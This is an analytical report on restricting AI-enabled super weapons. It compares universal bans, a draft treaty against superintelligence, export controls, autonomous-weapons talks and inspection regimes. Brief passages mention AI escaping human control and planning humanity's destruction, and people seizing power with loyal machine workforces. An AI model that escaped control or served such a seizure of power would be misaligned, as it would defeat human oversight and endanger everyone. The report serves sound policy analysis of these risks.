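# Who should be barred from developing AI-enabled super weapons: the criteria and their tradeoffs

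## What an AI-enabled super weapon is and what a restriction acts on

A super weapon would give its holder a decisive advantage over rivals or let a small group cause mass destruction. It is AI-enabled when artificial intelligence (AI) helps someone design it, build it or direct it in use. Nuclear and biological weapons are older examples of super weapons. They have stayed in the hands of a few states because they are expensive and the necessary materials and know-how are scarce. Non-proliferation efforts, which aim to stop weapons and the means to make them from spreading, have also helped.

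AI matters to this arrangement because an AI system can supply know-how. A dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to substantially help someone develop or use a super weapon. If systems have such capabilities, somebody has to decide which states, companies and people may not use them, and on what grounds. Some proposals would bar everyone. Others base the restriction on a measured level of capability, on nationality or alliance, or on an actor's intentions and record. Still others leave developers to vet their own customers. Judging between these proposals requires first settling which weapons a rule covers and exactly what it denies an actor.

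### What counts as a super weapon

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sorts super weapons by their effect on nuclear deterrence, in which nuclear-armed states don't attack each other because each could still strike back. Weapons in the lower tier, which the paper calls "subnuclear dominance", let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while leaving deterrence intact. The paper's examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that release an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones.

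The upper tier is "strategic monopoly", in which a weapon cancels rivals' deterrent and lets its holder decide their fate. This might result from a "transparent ocean", in which nuclear submarines could no longer hide, from the ability to locate every mobile missile launcher, or from a missile defence good enough to stop all retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues also allow for weapons that nobody has yet thought of, which is prudent but makes a rule harder to draft.

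Neither tier depends on how many people the weapon kills. A perfect missile shield kills nobody but belongs in the top tier. An engineered pathogen could kill millions yet give its maker no advantage, since infection does not stop at borders. Hendrycks and colleagues treat that danger separately, under terrorism. The definition of a super weapon therefore needs to cover both decisive advantage, where the relevant actor is a great power, and mass destruction by a few, where it is a cult or a single person.

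Drones can fall under both. They appear among the examples of subnuclear dominance, but an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction, because a large enough swarm can pass any casualty threshold. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, from the London defence institute RUSI, finds that non-state actors can already obtain the parts and skills for the simplest autonomous weapons, but that individually these weapons are fragile and make little difference to a modern army. Both judgements can hold because the danger comes from the number of drones used together, which a rule that classified drones individually would miss.

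### How AI contributes

In *AI and Cheap Weapons*, Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, distinguishes three ways AI adds to offensive power. It can widen access to existing weapons of mass destruction, it can help design new ones, and a sufficiently advanced system could itself be the attacker.

Wider access matters most where expertise is the bottleneck. Free advice would do little for a state seeking nuclear weapons, which would still have to pay for enrichment and heavy industry. Biological weapons require far less industrial equipment, and what's missing is usually skill. Choussat cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had plenty of money, but its attempts at biological weapons failed and its sarin was of poor quality, both because it lacked technical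 understanding. Choussat concludes that with better assistance its weapons would have been many orders of magnitude more lethal. The case shows that ignorance was an obstacle, but it is weaker evidence for the size of that increase because other obstacles might have remained.

The new weapons Choussat discusses are drone swarms and mirror life, hypothetical bacteria made of mirror-image molecules that natural immune defences might fail to recognise. Mirror life is so indiscriminate that most actors would have no use for it, but Choussat can imagine a desperate government wanting it as a deterrent or a doomsday cult wanting it for its own sake. The AI system as attacker is the most speculative of the three. It presupposes superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in every domain, which could plan and carry out a campaign instead of only advising on one.

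A further distinction applies across these routes. *Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study of AI and weapons of mass destruction for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, separates "uplift", which gives novices skills they lacked, from "raising the ceiling", which improves programmes that are already skilled and well funded. A restriction that prevents uplift may not stop these programmes from improving. For example, a chatbot that refuses questions about pathogens hinders amateurs but not a state laboratory with its own specialists and models.

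Developers can create a model that helps build weapons without intending to. Medical researchers who want a model that understands dangerous viruses may end up with one that can help weaponise them, and a model that a company trains to find and fix security holes can also find them for an intruder. Such technology is dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian purposes and military or harmful ones. Choussat observes that the skills that make models valuable are often the same ones that carry over to weapons. Dual use is the main reason to define carefully what a restriction covers.

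### The weapon, the capability and the inputs

A rule can restrict the finished weapon, the AI capability that helps design it, or the inputs to either. Disarmament treaties traditionally take the first approach, forbidding states from making or holding a type of weapon.

Restricting the capability means limiting what an AI system will do and for whom. A government or a company may set a capability threshold, the measured level at which a restriction applies, and test models against it. Above that level, the developer might withhold a function from everyone or offer vetted access, which gives the capability only to users who pass a check of their identity and purpose. Such tests exist, and Hendrycks and colleagues reported in March 2025 that some leading systems without safeguards already beat experts on numerous virology benchmarks.

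The inputs are more varied. For a nuclear weapon they include enriched uranium or plutonium, and for a chemical weapon, precursor chemicals. For AI they include the specialised chips that supply training compute. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Expertise is also an input, as are model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Hendrycks and colleagues class weights as an output because training produces them, but weights are an input for someone who wants help with a weapon, because whoever holds them can run the model. A developer who releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, in effect gives everyone access and cannot withdraw it.

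Restrictions meant to prevent an engineered pathogen can act on the weapon, the AI capability or the chips, and the choice determines who is affected. Suppose there is a vaccine laboratory in a country that its neighbours distrust, a secret state weapons programme with its own AI models, and a malicious individual in the country that makes the best chips. A ban on biological weapons does not affect the laboratory. The secret programme violates the ban but may not be caught, and the individual commits a crime that the police may discover too late. If commercial models are instead restricted from helping with the riskier kinds of pathogen research, the individual loses that help, and so does the laboratory unless it can obtain vetted access. The weapons programme continues with its own models. If the chip-making country bans sales of advanced chips to the distrusted country, it harms the laboratory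 as well as banks, film studios and weather services there that do no work on pathogens. The ban does not affect the individual, who lives in the chip-making country.

The three rules have the same aim, but each burdens different people. In general, the further removed a rule's target is from the weapon itself, the earlier the rule can take effect and the more people it affects who pose no threat.

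Chips nevertheless appeal to regulators because they are physical objects. Officials can count them, track shipments and inspect the buildings that house them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. They cite analyses that find a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. AI chips are scarce, as enriched uranium is, but they have about as many civilian uses as computers do. Enriched uranium has only a handful, all of which inspectors know well.

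Some weapons would also be unaffected by any restriction on advanced AI. Choussat (2026), in *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, argues that existing drones already suffice as weapons of mass destruction for an attacker willing to kill indiscriminately. He believes war could become far more destructive than that, but his concern in the essay is the destruction within reach of almost anyone, which AI is already increasing. If he is right about drones, a government that fears them has to act on the drones, their parts or their operators, because even a perfect system for licensing frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) would not reduce the threat.

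### Who decides, and about whom

Three kinds of body can decide whom to bar. States that join a treaty bind themselves, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have. A state that supplies something scarce can act alone through export controls, laws that require a government licence to transfer goods, software or knowledge to foreign places or people. Supplier states often coordinate, through the Nuclear Suppliers Group for nuclear materials and the Australia Group for chemical and biological ones. The developer of an AI system decides which requests the system refuses and which customers to serve, whether or not any government has asked it to.

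Treaties have a mixed record with technologies that resemble AI. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) compares international controls on earlier technologies. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are all under binding treaties, although the biological weapons treaty has only limited means of enforcement. For computer networks, there are reports by United Nations expert groups and non-binding restraints, and for the automation of military processes there are no controls. Dumbacher attributes the difference to physical effect, since intangible harms and many civilian uses make leaders less willing to accept controls, especially if controls mean giving up a national advantage. Autonomous weapons are an exception, because she lists them with the physical technologies but they are covered only by a political declaration. Still, the pattern suggests that states will find it easier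 to agree to ban a weapon than a capability.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets, which no country wants. Vaynman and Volpe propose that a cartel of leading states and companies jointly set standards, such as verifiable watermarks or distinct hardware, that make military systems recognisable.

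Restrictions could apply to great powers, smaller states, firms, organised groups or individuals. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect regulation to keep AI from great powers. They rely on the threat of mutual sabotage to restrain those states, and reserve non-proliferation for "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. The category therefore depends partly on size, although its name suggests only conduct. A leading AI firm is both a decider and a possible target of restrictions. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed another chapter to Kreps and colleagues, cites a study of how heads of AI projects, heads of state or generals might use a workforce of loyal machines to seize power.

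### Two ways to be wrong

Any decision-maker using any criterion can make two kinds of error. A false denial excludes an actor who would have used the capability harmlessly, such as the vaccine laboratory denied its chips. A false admission allows an actor who goes on to misuse the capability. The malicious individual whom the export control did not cover is a false admission even though no official reviewed his case, because leaving someone unrestricted also admits him.

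The two errors differ greatly in number and in weight. Suppose a million people apply to use a model that can help with pathogen research, and ten of them mean harm. A check that wrongly refuses one harmless applicant in a hundred, and catches nine of the ten dangerous ones, turns away about 10,000 harmless people and lets one dangerous person through. More than 99.9 percent of its refusals are mistakes. Whether it is a good check depends on what the mistakes cost. Write *p* for the share of applicants who mean harm, *d* for the rate of false denial among the harmless and *a* for the rate of false admission among the dangerous, and let *D* and *A* stand for the cost of one error of each kind. The expected cost per applicant is then

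(1 − *p*) · *d* · *D* + *p* · *a* · *A*.

With the figures above, the two terms are equal when one false admission does 10,000 times as much harm as one false denial. The ratio easily reaches that level for a weapon that could start a pandemic, but it may not for one that could kill a few people, in which case the same check would do more harm than good.

All of these quantities are hard to estimate, *A* most of all, because most people with bad intentions never act on them. Bajema and Zarka stress that a capability becomes a threat only when somebody chooses to use it, and that few non-state actors interested in biological weapons have acted on that interest, even though the relevant information has become easier to find over three decades. They warn that misjudging such a threat could be catastrophic, but that overreacting is also expensive.

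*D* depends on what the excluded people would have done, and some of them would have worked on defences. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose that dual-use technology should spread freely where it favours the defender, but be restricted where it favours the attacker and the possible harm is catastrophic. They would restrict biology, because a cure takes longer to develop than an outbreak takes to spread, and critical infrastructure, because its operators may leave known software faults unrepaired for years. Frequently updated software favours the defender more, so a refusal there is more likely to block defensive work.

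### The case against wonder weapons

Several scholars of international security doubt that AI will produce a decisive weapon. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published some of their essays in 2025. Most of the essays discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do all important human tasks as well as people can.

Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that, to escape nuclear deterrence, a state would need AI to give it either a first strike that destroys all of an adversary's nuclear weapons or a defence that stops practically all of them. The strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same time, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no possibility of a realistic test. As an illustration, if a plan had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable,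 and any single failure left a warhead free to retaliate, the plan would succeed about 37 percent of the time. Without tests, nobody could know even that figure. The adversary can also add decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Fearon thinks a near-perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve, and a state that feared one could deliver its weapons by means other than missiles.

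He also denies that wealth would be a substitute. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. A country that became enormously rich through AI would face the same obstacle the United States faces now.

This is a strong argument against a strategic monopoly, at least where the rival has protected its arsenal well. It has less force against subnuclear dominance, because most countries have no nuclear weapons. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, acknowledges this but gives other reasons to doubt that AI would bring such dominance. Enemies learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist often loses. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have ended with the German army encircled, and an AI system might have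 identified the best gamble without reducing its risk. Advantages in speed invite countermeasures, such as the jamming and netting used against drones in Ukraine. Military victory also does not ensure political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq, where it failed despite having enough firepower.

Weisiger accepts that cyberattack is where AI might most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin, but he doubts that even there it could leave an enemy defenceless, because he sees no reliable way for it to reach systems that aren't connected to a network. He also points out that human attackers, including Russia's in Ukraine, have never disabled a whole society. But that record is much weaker evidence about AI than about people, because the AI in question is assumed to find and exploit weaknesses far better than people do.

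*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) is more bluntly dismissive, putting the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. Lindsay adds that AI firms and defence contractors profit from exaggerating the threat, and that safety regulation conveniently burdens the smaller competitors of the firms that call for it. This warning about motives is relevant whenever a developer proposes to decide who gets access, but a motive to exaggerate does not show that a claim is false. Lindsay's estimate also concerns a single system that surpasses people in all areas, and a model that is good at virology but poor at everything else could still be dangerous.

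Even a mistaken belief in wonder weapons can do damage. Karl Mueller, also in Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they expect of a technology, so a state that wrongly thinks its rival will soon be impossible to deter might attack to prevent that.

If the sceptics are right, the first half of the definition loses most of its urgency, and so does the argument that great powers should be denied AI because it would let one of them dominate the rest. The sceptics themselves accept the second half. Dumbacher, who regards AGI as an information technology rather than a wonder weapon, concedes that language models can spread the knowledge behind weapons of mass destruction. Fearon expects AI's larger effect on physical security to be putting such weapons in more hands. He writes that if AI let individuals everywhere design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, more than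 one of the world's 8 billion people would try. He is slightly less worried about states, which have reason to fear retaliation and the infection of their own population. He hopes that the United States and China will find a common interest in control, as Washington and Moscow once did over the spread of nuclear weapons. But he expects the dual-use problem to be far more severe than it was for nuclear weapons, because wide scientific access to the technology probably has enormous benefits.

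It is less clear how many more actors could develop these weapons with AI's help. Bajema and Zarka spent a year surveying and interviewing specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and describe AI's effect over the next five to ten years as evolutionary but not yet revolutionary. Their evidence is expert judgement from 2025, which may date quickly because the models change every few months. The obstacles they list should change more slowly: obtaining materials, facilities and good data, and delivering a finished weapon. Their experts expect capable states to gain the most from AI because they have the classified data and staff to build their own tools. A small group using a public model must first know enough to tell the model's correct answers from its plausible mistakes.

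## Banning a weapon or capability for everyone

The simplest rule bars everyone. Officials don't have to work out who means harm, and no government has to explain why its own laboratories may do what a rival's may not. But harmless users lose whatever the ban covers, and each of them counts as a false denial. The only false admissions are people who break the ban. This tradeoff is good for a weapon nobody needs, but it gets worse as the ban extends upstream to capabilities and inputs that have many other uses.

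### Weapons defined by purpose

Two treaties already apply this rule to super weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, after pressure from governments, scientists and public health organisations (Kritski and Almeida, 2026, *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*). Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 imposes a similar ban, requires members to destroy their stocks, and provides for inspections to check compliance. Both treaties apply the same rules to every member, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their arsenals.

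Both conventions define banned weapons by purpose rather than by a list. The biological treaty covers any microbe or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, such as vaccine research. The chemical treaty covers any toxic chemical unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and amount fit that purpose. The chemical treaty's lists guide inspections and do not limit the ban. Chlorine is on none of them, and water companies buy it by the tonne, but a soldier who releases it over a town breaks the treaty. The test can give odd results. Police may use tear gas on rioters but armies may not use it on enemy soldiers, as Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study of past arms control from the Washington think tank CNAS.

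Defining weapons by purpose suits AI, which may produce weapons that no list anticipates. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes how researchers at a small American drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents and many molecules that the software rated as far deadlier. No official could have listed all of these in advance, but the convention covers any of them as soon as someone makes it for use as a weapon. It does not cover the search itself, because the company wanted no weapon and an AI model is neither a chemical nor a microbe. Members may not help others acquire a banned weapon, so a state that lent its models to a foreign weapons programme would be in breach. Otherwise the conventions ban only the weapons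 and do not restrict who may develop the dangerous AI capability.

Outsiders also struggle to judge a laboratory's purpose, because developing a vaccine against a pathogen takes much the same equipment as weaponising it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly enlarged its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people before Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. The treaty has no inspectors, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The Chemical Weapons Convention has done better, and its members had destroyed all their declared stocks by July 2023, although Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

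Both treaties bind states, which must then outlaw the weapons at home. Japan had belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1982, but Aum Shinrikyo still tried to make biological weapons there. A universal ban makes such a group criminal, but it doesn't remove any help the group can get from AI.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. They also asked funders not to support work aimed at creating them. One of the scientists, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had given up her own research towards a mirror cell.

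Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a laboratory that made mirror bacteria only to study them could claim a peaceful purpose. If the bacteria escaped, they might do as much harm as any weapon. The scientists therefore want nobody to make them, whatever the purpose. Society would give up little at present, because nobody has made mirror bacteria, no industry depends on them, and the scientists thought the first were at least a decade away. They would still allow research on mirror-image molecules, which may make useful drugs.

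Later meetings, in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September, dealt largely with where research should stop. Some of the early steps towards a mirror cell are useful in medicine, so stopping early would deprive patients of some benefits, while stopping just short of the finished organism would leave little work for anyone determined to complete it. The call has no legal force, and a doomsday cult would ignore it, but the cult could not do the work itself today, and the few specialists who might one day manage it need grants and colleagues. The ban would work by preventing anyone from ever developing the skill, which is possible only while nobody has it.

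### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop AI at a similarly early point. Their draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond people in cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They most fear a system that escapes human control, but they expect a halt to reduce deliberate misuse as well.

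Each party to the draft treaty would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. It would also help, or at least not obstruct, other parties' reasonable efforts to stop development in non-member states. A test based on the developer's purpose would be little use, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and a company with peaceful aims might build a banned system by accident. The draft therefore sets numerical limits and puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the parties are to assume that it was trying to build superintelligence.

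| What the rule applies to | Level | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Parties prohibit it |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Parties prohibit it |
| Any permitted training run | Above 10²² FLOP | The party reports it in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it |
| Any training run | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
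| AI chips in one place or one network | More than the capacity of 16 H100s | The owner keeps them in a declared facility open to inspection |

Sixteen Nvidia H100 processors cost about $500,000 in 2025, so almost no private individuals could afford to reach the chip limit. That limit complements the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running continuously would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with unmonitored chips could easily reach the lower figure but would need unusual patience to reach the upper one. A technical body could authorise exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

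These limits are below the scale developers have already reached. By mid-2025, they had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about three times that amount. People could keep using these models, partly because anyone may have downloaded the weights of the open ones, but nobody could legally train another on that scale or heavily retrain an old one. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses and leave the exact values to negotiators.

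The most contentious part is a ban on research. Better methods have been cutting the training compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now would take 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. Parties would therefore have to stop work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training methods that evade monitoring, and on better AI chips. Research for particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue if it did not advance general abilities. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations.

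Within 120 days, a party would also have to locate every chip cluster above the limit, move it to a declared facility and submit a register, which it would update every 90 days. Each transfer of AI chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Scher and colleagues admit that these obligations would cost industry a great deal, might expose secrets, and would surrender the American lead in AI. They think a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be enough to justify them.

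### How the ban divides states

The draft bans everyone from building superintelligence, but who may own AI chips depends on membership. It reserves supervised AI activity for members, along with the chips and factories that could be dangerous without supervision. Chip sales between members carry a presumption of approval, while sales of AI chips and the machines that make them to non-members carry a presumption of denial. Other advanced computer chips may go to non-members only with authorisation and tracking.

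If a vaccine laboratory's government refuses to admit American and Chinese inspectors, the laboratory cannot buy AI chips, even if nobody suspects it of anything, because eligibility depends only on what its government has signed. The laboratory might still rent computing time in a member state, since the chips there would be supervised and the sales rules do not bar remote use. Scher and colleagues mention that parties could bar remote use too.

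The exclusion is meant to deny unsupervised chips to anyone who might use them for a secret project, and to give hesitant governments a reason to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies similar pressure by restricting trade in certain chemicals with non-members. But those chemicals are a small part of any economy, whereas a country without AI chips might fall behind in medicine, finance and science. A government could join because it fears falling behind, without being convinced by the ban, and would then have good reason to look for ways around the ban.

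Members would not be equal either. The United States and China would initially be the only states on an executive council, where each could veto the technical body's decisions. A laboratory in Brazil or India would need the consent of inspectors from both countries to train a medium-sized model. Scher and colleagues justify this arrangement by the two countries' lead in AI, and would allow the council to expand. Although the ban would exempt nobody, two states would supervise the rest. Non-members would face export controls, sanctions and, if they tried to build superintelligence, possible action to disrupt the project.

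### When arms bans have held

Drawing on history, Scharre and Lamberth find that arms control works best when it is both desirable and feasible. States judge whether a ban is desirable by weighing a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising they consider it. Feasibility depends on whether states know exactly what the ban forbids, can comply in wartime, and can tell whether others comply. It also helps if only a few states have to agree.

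Whether a ban holds depends mostly on the weapon's military value. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, yet the states that have them keep them because nothing else gives the same advantage. Chemical weapons have some use, if only because soldiers fight badly in gas masks, but most states judge that it does not outweigh the suffering and the likely retaliation in kind. A clear rule also helps, and every soldier understands "no gas". Limits on submarine warfare in the early twentieth century failed because submarines could not observe them in practice, and commanders abandoned restraint once they found this out.

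Emery-Xu and colleagues are more pessimistic, finding no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology they could not readily replace. Some of the successes in Scharre and Lamberth's study fit this pattern. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has held, but armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. States that gave up poison gas kept high explosives. The 1972 limits on missile defences left the United States and the Soviet Union with the missiles they used to deter each other. The finding is a reason for caution, but few weapons have been both powerful and irreplaceable, so the sample is too small to establish a general rule.

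Chemical and biological weapons look relatively easy to ban on most of these conditions, and mirror bacteria look easier still because they would have so little military value. Superintelligence could prove easy or hard to ban. The draft needs only a few states to begin with, and chips are easier to find than ideas. But the boundary is unclear, which is why the draft needs numerical proxies, and the military value of superintelligence depends on whether anyone could control it. If its builder could not, a state would lose no more by giving it up than by giving up mirror bacteria. But a system that obeyed its builder might be the most valuable weapon ever made, and it would have no substitute.

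Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. He thinks testing models before release or controlling their export would not be nearly enough to address the threat. His argument would persuade a leader who shares his view of the danger, but one who trusts his own engineers to keep control would see a ban as a demand to give up an enormous advantage. Nobody can yet settle the technical question of whether such AI can be controlled, and disagreement over it will probably decide whether a treaty is possible.

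### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Diplomats have been trying for more than a decade to restrict autonomous weapons, a less exotic technology than super weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon chooses its target and attacks without a person approving the strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) stresses that many military drones do not qualify, because a human operator still makes those decisions. Humanitarian law already applies to all of these weapons, but campaigners want a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states banned blinding lasers in 1995.

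It is hard to establish how widely such weapons are already used. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) relays reports that a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Ukrainian investigators and other experts who examined the wreckage found an ordinary Nvidia chip and concluded that the onboard AI had picked the target. By contrast, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) describes the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control. An attack may leave no public evidence of what the operator decided, which would also make violations of a ban hard to prove.

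The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had left open whether it should be binding. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch jointly asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, while the United States, Israel and Russia objected. The United States had proposed spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines.

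Because the treaty's members decide by consensus, the objectors prevailed. The conference ended early on 21 November and gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations only a month before.

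This result is what one would expect from Scharre and Lamberth's conditions. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard writes that these weapons appeal to militaries because they can work without a constant radio link, make up for shortages of soldiers, and be cheap enough to lose. He adds that states have not fully agreed on a definition. He also blames the idea that the only choice is between a binding treaty and nothing, which has displaced discussion of intermediate measures. Even the Red Cross would prohibit only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and would restrict the rest.

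Supportive states could negotiate elsewhere, as they did with landmines. According to WGCU, the United States never ratified the resulting Ottawa Convention, but over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stocks. A treaty can therefore influence a country that doesn't join. But armies could defend ground without landmines, and a ban that a weapon's main producers reject may restrain only states that had no plans to use it. It would do even less to restrain non-state actors, who can already assemble the simplest of these weapons.

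### Cheating and inspection

Another objection to a ban on AI capabilities is that rivals would sign it and cheat. According to an analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), China favours AI arms control because American courts would make American firms obey, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese firms did not. China is also behind in some critical areas, so a halt would suit it. The analysis compares such cheating to German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet conduct in the Cold War. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that cheating can happen on a vast scale, but the treaty it violated had no inspectors, so the case is as much a reason to demand inspection as to refuse a treaty.

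Countries have failed to agree on inspections before. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*. They did not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

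States have good reason to hesitate, because the openness that reassures a rival can also show it where to strike. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) takes this trade-off from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. The trade-off is more severe for AI than for missiles. Inspectors can count missiles without weakening them, but cataloguing cyberweapons may ruin them, because a cyberweapon loses most of its value once the target knows about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that great powers have never submitted to monitoring as invasive as the nuclear inspections that smaller states accept.

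Politics can also prevent inspections. Treaties often let one member demand a challenge inspection of another, but Uppsala University (2026) finds that states do not use this right when a great power backs the suspect. It proposes that unusual computing patterns should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, the executive council approves challenge inspections and needs consensus for its proactive decisions. If approving an inspection counts as a proactive decision, the United States or China could block an inspection of itself or a friendly state.

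### One builder instead of none

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare four ways to govern military AI among states. The first combines non-proliferation with norms of use, and is the only multilateral option with a strong record for powerful military technologies. It exempts states that already have the technology, and may work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons because ordinary people use AI on ordinary devices. The second is a cap on everyone's AI development, backed by intrusive monitoring. The draft superintelligence treaty takes this approach. The third is an international monopoly, in which a single organisation controls the most advanced AI. The fourth is hegemony, in which one country gets so far ahead that it can set the terms for the others.

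Many scholars and policymakers preferred a monopoly for nuclear technology in the 1940s. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, and the Soviet Union refused. For AI, a monopoly would be easier to verify than a cap. Under a cap, inspectors must distinguish permitted work from forbidden work inside thousands of data centres, and may have to examine code. If only one organisation is allowed to work at the frontier, inspectors only need to check that nobody else is operating on that scale.

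A monopoly, however, keeps the capability in existence and gives one body a power that the draft treaty would deny to all. Every government has to trust whoever runs that body. Emery-Xu and colleagues say this could erode national sovereignty. They worry more about hegemony, which could arise without anyone agreeing to it. The United States did not use its brief nuclear monopoly to dominate the world, but they see no reason to assume that the first builder of transformative AI would show the same restraint. They think it is too soon to say which of the other three options is most feasible.

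A ban may also lead to something close to a monopoly. Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could eventually lift their restrictions if, among other conditions, there were a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. States deciding whether to join such a ban would want to know who would run the project.

### Whether restraint is rational

A treaty of either kind needs the United States and China, and Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, contend that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each. A simple calculation shows what such a claim depends on. Let *V* be the advantage a country gains if it alone builds the most advanced AI and keeps control of it, *C* the harm it suffers if control fails, and *q* the probability of failure. Counting mutual restraint as zero, building alone is worth

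(1 − *q*) · *V* − *q* · *C*,

so a country whose rival holds back should hold back too whenever *q* is greater than *V* ÷ (*V* + *C*). If disaster would be nine times as bad as success would be good, a chance of failure above 10 percent is enough. An optimist about control puts *q* lower and reaches the opposite answer from the same formula.

A country has less reason to hold back if its rival is going to build the weapon anyway. The danger then exists whatever the country does, and holding back may only give the rival the advantage. A government that would gladly stop if its rival also stopped may therefore race if it expects the rival to keep building. Reliable information about what the rival is doing can be more useful to such a government than any promise.

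That makes verification central. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers, explores the same possibility and its limits. However, the dialogue that the US and China agreed to in September 2026 has no means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

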